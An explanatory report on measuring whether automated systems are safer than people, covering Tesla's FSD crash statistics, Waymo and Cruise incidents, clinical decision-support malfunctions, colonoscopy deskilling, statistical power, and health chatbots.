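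### Regulators and Tesla's European evidence

Ten of the 11 traffic safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called it misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. NHTSA referred questions about the safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The FTC declined to comment.

In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about the airbag mismatch, the age of the cars, the five-second window and the lost transmissions (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them, and why it let Tesla redact the details of its crash reports. They also urged NHTSA to make companies report their mileage. They requested answers by 6 July, but NHTSA does not appear to have replied publicly.

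Tesla had also used the national comparison in Europe. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes slides sent to Swedish regulators in April. In them, Tesla claimed that FSD went over seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver and could have saved 32,000 lives. That is about four fifths of US road deaths in 2024. The estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the one it replaces.

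The Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, approved FSD that month. It told Reuters that it does not rely on marketing claims or outside statistics and had run its own tests on tracks and public roads. Tesla said in its filing that the North American crash data went through a months-long audit with RDW. An audit can confirm the crash and mileage figures, but it does not correct for FSD miles being less difficult than manual ones.

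Tesla's own test drivers covered 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries before approval, with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance", according to the filing. Manually driven Teslas in North America average only about 0.4 major collisions over that distance, so the absence of any is weak evidence of FSD's safety.

The first results from European customers are stronger. EVwire's *Tesla FSD Supervised is 5.2x safer than manual driving after 65M km* (2026) reports no highway collisions in 41.9 million km driven with FSD in five countries between April and July 2026. EVANNEX (2026), a blog run by a seller of Tesla accessories, reports 88 highway collisions in 429.3 million km for manually driven Teslas. At that rate, the FSD cars would have had 8.6 collisions. If chance were the only source of error, zero collisions would imply a reduction of at least 57 percent. However,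 drivers still chose when to use the system, and the data cover the first few months of use by its earliest European customers.

### The 2017 Autosteer claim

In January 2017, NHTSA reported that airbag crashes in Teslas had fallen by almost 40 percent, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after the cars received Autosteer, a lane-centring feature. The research firm Quality Control Systems sued for the data and published a reanalysis in 2019. It found that more than half of the cars had no exact mileage for when Autosteer was installed, and that NHTSA had left out miles it could not place before or after installation.

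Leaving out miles raises a crash rate. A hypothetical group of cars has 8 crashes in the 10 million miles before an update and 8 in the 10 million miles after it. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing from the data, the rate appears to fall 40 percent, from 1.33 to 0.8 crashes per million miles, when it actually stayed at 0.8.

Of the 43,781 cars, 5,714 had complete mileage data, and their crash rate rose by 59 percent after Autosteer was installed. The original data therefore could not support a claim of improvement. The increase is also poor evidence that Autosteer was dangerous, because those cars were a small and possibly unusual part of the fleet.

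### Assigning FSD at random

Tesla could measure the effect of FSD by recruiting willing owners and making the system available to them only in randomly chosen months. The drivers, their cars and most of their journeys would be the same whether or not FSD was available. Mazzae and colleagues did something similar with antilock brakes, but with only 12 commuters.

Researchers would count every crash in the months when FSD was available, whether or not it was on. The comparison would then include difficult miles that drivers chose to drive themselves, and the count would be the same whether a driver took over 5 or 30 seconds before impact. Researchers could use insurance and police records to find crashes that Tesla's transmitters missed, along with injuries to people outside the car.

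Drivers who are used to FSD might be out of practice in the months without it, which would make the system look safer than it is. Tesla could avoid this by giving a year's free access to randomly chosen owners who had never had FSD and comparing all their crashes with those of similar owners who were not chosen. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States, driving over 30 billion miles a year, so it could run a much larger trial than the antilock brake researchers could.

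## Incident reports and the failures that crash rates miss

Even a trial that counted every crash would miss a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Investigators usually learn of such failures from single incidents, complaints and interviews. These can show what goes wrong, and often why, but they can't show how frequently it happens unless someone has also recorded the exposure, which here is the number of stopped buses the cars met.

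### Errors that ordering software made easier

Most studies of electronic prescribing counted the kinds of error already known from paper orders. Koppel and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, looked instead for errors that the software encouraged. At an American teaching hospital, they surveyed 261 junior doctors, held 32 interviews and five focus groups, and watched doctors and nurses at work. They found 22 ways the ordering system made medication errors more likely.

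In one kind of failure, some doctors took the dose sizes listed on the ordering screen as a guide to how much to prescribe, when the list only showed what the pharmacy stocked. If the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets of a drug that patients usually need at 20 or 30 mg, a doctor who rarely prescribed it might order 10 mg. In another, patients' antibiotics lapsed because they needed fresh approval after a few days. Staff put the reminder on the paper chart, but doctors now ordered by computer and often missed it.

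About three quarters of the junior doctors said they had seen such problems. The study collected their recollections rather than counting wrong orders, and it did not compare electronic ordering with paper, so it is compatible with Nuckols and colleagues' finding that electronic ordering roughly halves medication errors. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* also accepts that errors fall overall, but cites case studies in which the more severe ones increased.

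A catalogue like this is most useful as a list of things to count. In *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2014) measured the incidence of errors that ordering software might introduce. They observed staff and reviewed charts in two surgical intensive care units for four months, covering ten categories of high-risk drugs. To calculate the net effect from such rates, researchers would also need the same counts from units that still used paper.

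### Alerts that silently stopped

An alert that fails to appear gives a doctor nothing to notice, unlike a confusing screen. *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) described four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working when somebody changed the drug's internal code in another system. Another alert, about testing children for lead, stopped after an accidental edit.

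The other two faults produced unwanted alerts. A software upgrade set off many spurious ones, and an error in an outside drug database led the system to suggest drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one.

Ninety-three percent of the hospital information chiefs who answered the researchers' survey had experienced at least one malfunction. Those who had experienced one may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of faulty decision support, quotes the researchers' conclusion that hospitals' testing and monitoring were inadequate to catch such faults before they reached users.

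In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine more cases from several organisations. A common cause was a faulty list of the ways a patient can take a drug. If the list includes eye drops and creams, an alert meant for tablets can fire for a product that barely enters the bloodstream. Similar faults recur in different hospitals, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, so hospitals can use each other's cases to decide where to look for faults.

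These faults also limit how long a trial result stays valid. A hospital that measured a benefit from its thyroid alert would have kept assuming that benefit after the alert stopped.

### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but hit her as well. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over out of traffic.

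In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise attributed the dragging to software that had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash, found that the woman's feet and lower legs had been visible to a camera throughout, but the software did not classify or track her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* quotes Exponent's conclusion that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

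A crash rate would count the Cruise dragging incident as one injury crash, just as it would if the car had stayed where it first stopped. The written descriptions could also have misled researchers. Smith (2024), a law professor, notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA. Cruise's earlier reports had left it out, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

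Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. On the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 4.8 million miles. If every such Cruise collision had caused a serious injury, the defect alone would have caused serious crashes at 5 to 48 percent of the human rate from all causes. A fleet with the defect could therefore still have been safer than human drivers overall. Over 50 million miles, the distance in the IIHS study of Waymo, the defect would lead to between 0.5 and 5 such collisions on average.

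NHTSA was also investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts, of which five were collisions and three caused injuries. A crash rate would leave out the other 1,108. Some of these may have been near misses that pointed to a defect, and others may have been cases in which the car sensibly gave way. NHTSA closed the investigation because Cruise had recalled the software and gone out of business.

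### Waymo cars and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and children are getting on or off. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too soon after stopping for these buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature that keeps its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, so the system could treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and move it on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

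Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the street (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined because it believed its software fix was sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

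But another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, this time after a human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

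In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. The agency has not yet reached a conclusion. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

The five other vehicles show that people break this rule too, but not whether they break it more often than Waymo's cars do. Researchers could use bus cameras to help find out, by counting the driverless and human-driven cars that met each stopped bus and the share of each that passed it. This would compare people and software on the same buses and streets.

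### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped vehicles near her school in Santa Monica. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

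Waymo said the car had slowed to 6 mph before it hit the child, TechSpot reports. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) says the company also cited a model in which an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the software's faster reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) uses a different test, whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. A driver who expects children to run out might go more slowly, and a small difference in speed could have mattered. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance. This car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point from less than about 15.9 mph (the square root of 253) would have stopped before reaching the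 child. This is only a rough guide, because the speeds are rounded and a slower car would have reached that point at a different moment.

### Blocking emergency crews

In July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked emergency vehicles, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare exceptions. The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo as the letter's obvious target.

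The letter gives neither the number of incidents nor the length of the delays, so it can't show whether driverless cars obstruct crews more often than human drivers do. The harm would also be hard to find, because if a patient dies after an ambulance arrives late, the death will appear in medical records and not in crash data. Researchers could start by comparing ambulance arrival times on trips that met a blocked road with those on similar trips that did not.

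| | How a crash rate records it | Exposure needed for a rate of this failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car dragging a pedestrian | One injury crash, with no sign of the dragging | Collisions in which a person is under or in front of the car |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | Not at all | Stopped school buses that the cars met |
| Waymo car hitting a child | One injury crash | Trips past schools as children arrive or leave |
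| Cars blocking emergency crews | Only if vehicles collide | Emergency vehicles and scenes that the cars met |

### One defect in every car

If one driver misunderstands the rule about school buses, other drivers don't start making the same mistake, but the defect in the Waymo recall was in all 3,067 cars at once. Similarly, one changed drug code at the Boston hospital stopped the thyroid alert for every patient who needed it.

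A software release can give every car in a fleet the same defect, so a good past record can be a poor guide to the next release. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark predicted. Suppose a new release raised their rate to 0.51 per million miles, more than twice the human rate. The fleet's cumulative record would still look better than human drivers' for another 185 million miles, during which the cars would have about 95 of these crashes. To catch the problem sooner, regulators and companies would need to look at individual incidents or at each release separately.

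The advantage of software is that a company can correct it in every vehicle. Waymo updated its fleet in 12 days, whereas years of teaching drivers how to use antilock brakes did not eliminate the extra run-off-road deaths.

A software fix removes one cause of a failure, but other causes can lead to the same failure. Waymo's November update addressed the feature that moved cars on too early and made other changes to how cars behave around school buses, but a remote worker's wrong answer could still send a car past a school bus. Fixes can also introduce new faults. The school bus fault came from an update to the system's predictions.

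### Whether a lower total is enough

Supporters of a "positive balance of risk" argue that safety should be judged by total harm. They say delaying a safer technology because of one defect leaves people exposed to human drivers, and the resulting deaths matter as much as any the defect would have caused.

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017), of the research organisation RAND, modelled introducing driverless cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver and waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In nearly all of their scenarios, the earlier introduction saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. By a rough calculation, if cars that were 10 percent safer had done a tenth of American driving in 2024, they would have prevented about 390 deaths, or 1 percent of that year's total.

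The argument for introducing the cars early assumes that they stay in service, since an early introduction saves few lives if a shocking failure ends it. After the dragging, California suspended Cruise's permit, calling its cars a risk to the public (Insurance Journal, 2023). Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide.

Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety requires limits on particular dangers as well as a good average. People already judge human drivers this way. A court would not excuse a driver for running a red light just because she had driven for 20 years without a crash.

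Koopman is also concerned about who bears the risk. Suppose driverless cars reduced a city's road deaths from 100 to 70 a year, with deaths inside cars falling from 80 to 40 but pedestrian deaths rising from 20 to 30. Many of those pedestrians would never have chosen to use the cars. A total that weights all deaths equally would hide this shift in risk, so researchers should report the harm to each group separately.

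Waymo's crash figures do not show a transfer of this kind. When the company announced the school bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The objection applies more strongly to patients waiting for an ambulance, because they may face a new risk that the crash figures don't include.

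The two views often lead to the same decision, since a company can usually correct a defect without giving up the safety benefits of its cars. They conflict when a fix takes time or may not have worked, as when Austin asked Waymo to stop during school travel times. At the injury crash rates Waymo reports, replacing the suspended service mile for mile with average human drivers would have added about 0.3 injury crashes per 100,000 miles. A suspension would reduce total harm only if it prevented more harm than that around school buses, and nineteen violations without a collision are too little evidence to tell whether it would. Someone who holds Koopman's view could still support the suspension on the grounds that the children at the bus stop should not have to face a known and avoidable danger for the benefit of other road users.

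### How regulators use both tests

NHTSA weighs total costs and benefits when it sets standards for new vehicles, but American law also requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, even if their overall crash rate is low. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, so the comparison helped the company judge the risk but did not alone determine its decision.

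In its letter about emergency crews, NHTSA praised driverless technology's potential to reduce human error but called cars that obstruct those crews a danger to the public. Three weeks later, the agency allowed Zoox, another robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, notes that the letter was not binding and set no performance standard. A bill in Congress would require operators to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to clear their cars from a closed area within two minutes of being notified.

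Texas and San Francisco have also responded to autonomous vehicles impeding emergency response. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026), and San Francisco has considered fines (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

The German ethics commission that called for a positive balance of risk also wrote that people who create mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also combines two tests. It requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make roads safer overall and to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

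## How many events and years an answer takes

Deaths are rare per mile driven or patient seen, so it can take years to show that even a system with a perfect record is safer than people.

### What a record of zero deaths proves

Suppose a driverless fleet has covered N miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of covering one mile without a death is 1 − r. The chance of covering all N is (1 − r) multiplied by itself N times, which for a small r is very close to e^(−rN). The 95 percent upper limit on the rate is the value of r at which a record this clean would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

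e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = 2.996, so r ≈ 3 ÷ N

After 100 million miles without a death, the true rate could still be as high as 3 deaths per 100 million miles.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used an equivalent formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to match human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3 ÷ N equal to that rate gives N = 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

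Waymo's driverless cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, close to the 275 million needed. That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the upper limit on the death rate to about 4.7 ÷ N and the distance needed to 435 million miles. The national rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo because it covers freeways, trucks and motorcycles.

The IIHS comparison uses a human rate of roughly one fatal crash per 50 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about five fatal crashes by June 2026. For their rate to be statistically significantly lower, they would need to have been in one at most. If the cars had halved the risk, the chance of their being in one or none would be only 29 percent. With an 80 percent reduction, it would be 74 percent. Waymo calculates in advance how many miles it needs to detect a difference in each type of crash,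 and makes the comparison only when it has that many.

### How many events a comparison needs

*Power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 11 billion miles for a study to have 80 percent power to detect a death rate 20 percent below the human one. The figure was 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

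The RAND formula uses a bell-curve approximation, which is accurate only when there are many events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using it with low crash counts, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, since a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance, but it matters for large improvements. For cars with 80 percent fewer deaths, the formula gives 177 million miles, which cannot be right because even cars with no deaths need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

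Medical trials compare the share of patients harmed in two groups. If the share is p₁ without the tool and p₂ with it, the usual formula is:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power.

| Harmed without the tool | Harmed with it | Patients in each group | Patients harmed, both groups |
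|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 70 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 | 620 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 353,000 | 640 |

The number of harmed patients a trial needs barely depends on how common the harm is. Detecting a halving of the harm rate takes about 70 harmed patients, and detecting a fall of one fifth takes over 600. Rare harms need bigger trials because cases accumulate more slowly.

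Agweyu and colleagues planned their Kenyan trial around the first row. They increased the number of patients by half because patients of the same clinical officer tend to have similar results, and they allowed for 10 percent dropping out. That brings the total to about 7,700, and they aimed for 9,000. The trial recorded 196 treatment failures, plenty to detect a halving but less than a third of the number needed to detect a fall of one fifth.

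### Why answers take longer than the arithmetic suggests

Even with tens of thousands of U.S. road deaths to study each year, researchers took more than 15 years to determine the net effect of antilock brakes on safety.

| | First wide use | Early study of real use | Settled answer | Data behind that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | 1991–92 | Highway Loss Data Institute, 1994 | Kahane and Dang, 2009 | Crashes from 1995 to 2007 |
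| Electronic prescribing | 2010s, after a 2009 law | Han and colleagues, 2005 | Nuckols and colleagues, 2014, for prescribing errors; none for deaths | 16 pooled studies |
| Computer-aided mammography | Early 2000s | Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | Mammograms from 2003 to 2009 |
| Emergency braking | Model years 2015–23 | Cicchino, 2017 | PARTS, 2025, for rear-end crashes; none for deaths | Model years 2015–23 |
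| Driverless taxis | Still only some cities | Waymo, 2024, on 7.1 million miles | Teoh and colleagues, 2026, for police-reportable crashes; none for deaths | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| AI Consult in Kenya | One clinic network, 2025 | Korom and colleagues, 2025 | None for patients' health | April to July 2025 |

Answers are delayed partly because products spread slowly. A few BMW, Lincoln and Mercedes models had antilock brakes as standard in 1985, but the brakes became common only when General Motors put them on most of its cars in 1991 and 1992. Even then, most cars on the road were older and lacked them. The Highway Loss Data Institute published the first statistical analysis in January 1994. It found little or no effect on insurance claims, but Kahane and Dang point out that many of those claims came from low-speed bumps that the brakes could not have prevented.

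Records and analysis take time too. Kahane and Dang's data ended in December 2007, and their report came out 20 months later. The mammography studies appeared five or six years after their last mammograms. The Kenyan team submitted its paper five months after enrolling the last patient, and the journal accepted it five and a half months later.

Users also need time to learn, so early results may not last. Antilock brakes were at first linked to a rise in fatal run-off-road crashes, but the rise later shrank, perhaps because drivers had learned to use the brakes. At Penda, an evaluator who stopped after the first month, before the clinics coached their staff, would have missed most of the fall in treatment errors.

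The effect of electronic prescribing on deaths is still unsettled more than 20 years after Pittsburgh switched to it, because most hospitals introduced it without a comparison group. Another decade of before-and-after studies would have the same problem.

### When a result applies to the next version

A ten-year study of a car's brakes can still help its drivers, because a car may stay on the road for 15 years, but software changes much faster. The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and newer models had replaced it by the time the results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

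Parts of the result probably still apply. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the advice, and a better model would not change that. Clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that reviewers examined, and a better model might not change that either. But the rate of unsafe advice depends heavily on the model.

A result is more likely to carry over when a new version works and is used in the same way as the old one. For example, every version of emergency braking detects an obstacle and brakes, and the driver doesn't need to do anything differently. PARTS found only a modest improvement between older and newer models, so the older figure would have only slightly underestimated the newer models' benefit. By contrast, a new language model may make different mistakes, sound more confident or interrupt more often, any of which could change how clinicians respond.

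Evidence of a benefit also carries over to new software better than evidence that rare failures are absent. If a new version passes every test that the old one passed, it will probably still prevent the errors that the old one prevented. But it may also introduce new failures, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. For those failures, the count of trouble-free miles starts again at zero. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every ten weeks, each release covers 40 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the release's death rate could be as high as 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the American average in 2013.

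Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because splitting them would reduce the study's statistical power, and it tests each release separately before using it. Combining them is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the fleet has avoided so far, but not for judging the next release.

Researchers can easily test a new version on old cases to check, in part, whether earlier results carry over to it. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised notes, the tool's advice and the reviewers' ratings for 2,000 visits. Anyone could then run a newer model on the same notes and have physicians compare the advice. This would show whether the newer model had become worse at spotting dangerous prescriptions, but not whether officers would act on its advice.

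### Loss of skill

Some harms appear only after people have used a tool for months. A doctor who relies on software to find something may become worse at finding it alone, which matters when the software fails or is unavailable. A trial that compares care with and without the tool over a few weeks may miss this decline.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients tend to prevent more cancers. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors did not choose when to use it.

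| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5) in about three months. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the software caused the fall, a control group of doctors who have grown used to it does not give a randomised trial a true human baseline. In the last two rows, the software seems to raise detection by 2.9 points. But detection with the software was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors achieved before they had it, a difference that could be chance.

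There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but the study did not record the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients. As Sánchez notes, the season and any existing trend could also have played a part, and the study had no comparison group of doctors without the software to reveal such effects.

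The fall was also very uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, and the men's drop could be due to chance. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 percent, lost 12 percentage points. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain part of the result.

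It is unclear whether patients were worse off. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. That is reassuring, but the numbers are too small to rule out a fall of nearly half.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, preferred to call the change "skill reallocation". They argued that doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may pay more attention to other things, such as seeing the whole bowel lining, and that this is dangerous only if hospitals let the old skill lapse. They recommended regular practice with the software off. Their account is plausible, but the study had no measure of how thoroughly doctors examined the bowel, so it cannot show whether anything else improved. In reply, three of the study's researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous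 trials.

Later evidence is mixed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a prospective trial that found neither a loss nor a gain in skill. Future studies could use a measure that ignores the smallest growths. Norway's colonoscopy registry measures the share of examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 mm, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* adopted that measure.

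### What less severe events can predict

Waiting for deaths is slow, so researchers often count milder harms instead. This works if the ratio of severe to mild harm stays the same. If one crash in 200 is fatal with or without the automation, a 30 percent fall in crashes means a 30 percent fall in deaths.

Antilock brakes changed that ratio because they reduced crashes overall but not fatal ones. Rear-wheel antilock systems on light trucks had earlier shown a similar pattern. Kahane and Dang report that in three states, non-fatal rollovers fell by about 30 percent and non-fatal side impacts with fixed objects by about 20 percent, but that national data showed no fall in fatal run-off-road crashes. A regulator who relied on the non-fatal crashes would have expected the systems to save lives.

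Milder events predict severe ones more reliably when they are close in severity and happen in the same way. In 41 percent of the vehicle collisions Waymo reports to the government, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph, so these collisions are of little use for predicting deaths. Serious injuries are more informative. Waymo counts them together with deaths, which provides more events. Counting serious injuries alone would also make a system look safer if it turned some of those injuries into deaths, and the combined count avoids this error.

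Colonoscopy has a similar problem. Finding more adenomas normally means less cancer later, but many of the extra ones that software finds are tiny. The software also leads doctors to remove 11 to 39 percent more harmless growths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, and no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces cancer or deaths.

### Near misses and simulations

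Near misses are much more common than injuries. When NHTSA investigated Cruise, it counted more than 200 reported conflicts with pedestrians for every collision. A sudden rise in such conflicts after a software update would be a good reason to investigate at once.

Near misses are less useful for comparing machines with people. A car that reacts faster than a person can brake later and harder with the same margin of safety, so counting hard stops would wrongly make it look more dangerous. In a hospital, pharmacists may intercept more bad orders because doctors are making more mistakes or because the pharmacists have become better at noticing them. Researchers first need to find out how often each kind of near miss leads to harm, separately for people and for the machine. To do that, they still have to wait for some of the injuries that they hoped not to wait for.

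Simulation can provide evidence without waiting for injuries to occur. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their software in place of a human driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software would remove many human failures, but it cannot show how many failures the software would add, because people caused every crash in the set.

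### Staged release

A developer can also release a system to a few users first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. The developer can use the 3 ÷ N rule to decide how large each stage should be. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, the developer needs about 30,000 uses, and somebody has to be checking for it. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot projects for driverless cars, with liability shared between companies, insurers, the government and consumers, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

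A small early stage can mislead if the first users are more careful than later ones or the first places are easier. Choosing the users and places at random largely avoids this. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in which 42 randomly selected US veterans' facilities had the detection software and 97 others served as controls. Adenoma detection rose at the facilities with the software. If the control facilities go without it for several more years, researchers could also compare cancer rates between the two groups. They could also switch the software off on some days to see whether doctors have lost skill. Once every facility has the software, neither comparison will be possible.

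## Claims that AI assistants reduce harm to the people they advise

The Kenyan clinical officers could examine the patient and reject bad advice, but a member of the public who asks a chatbot about a pain or a low mood has to judge the answer alone. Bove (2026), in *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor*, reports an OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans had recently used AI for a health question. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that about one in eight American adolescents and young adults use chatbots for some kind of mental health support.

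### The claims

The statements closest to a net safety claim are cautious. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* criticizes lawmakers for ignoring the possibility that chatbots "might actually be helping more people than it's hurting". OpenAI calls ChatGPT "an important ally" for American patients. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's safeguards had to protect fragile people without making ChatGPT less useful to everyone else (TechRadar, *It is genuinely hard*, 2026). None of these statements quantifies the harm prevented or caused.

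Developers also describe cases where a chatbot prevented harm. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) recounts one from Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business. A hospital doctor prescribed her a standard antibiotic, and ChatGPT, which had her medical history, warned that the drug could reactivate a life-threatening infection from years before. This is good evidence that a chatbot can catch a dangerous prescription. But a pharmacist might have caught it too, and the story doesn't show how often chatbots raise false alarms about drugs that patients need.

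Altman has sounded less confident about suicide. In September 2025, he reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide take their own lives each week, so if a tenth of them use ChatGPT, some 1,500 may have talked to it first. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said (Fortune, 2025). His estimate can't show whether ChatGPT does more harm than good, because it leaves out everyone who talked to ChatGPT and lived.

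### What people would have done instead

A driverless taxi can be compared with a human driver, but a chatbot has to be compared with whatever each user would have turned to instead, which could be a doctor, a web search, a friend or nothing at all. The same assistant can therefore be a net benefit to some people and a net harm to others.

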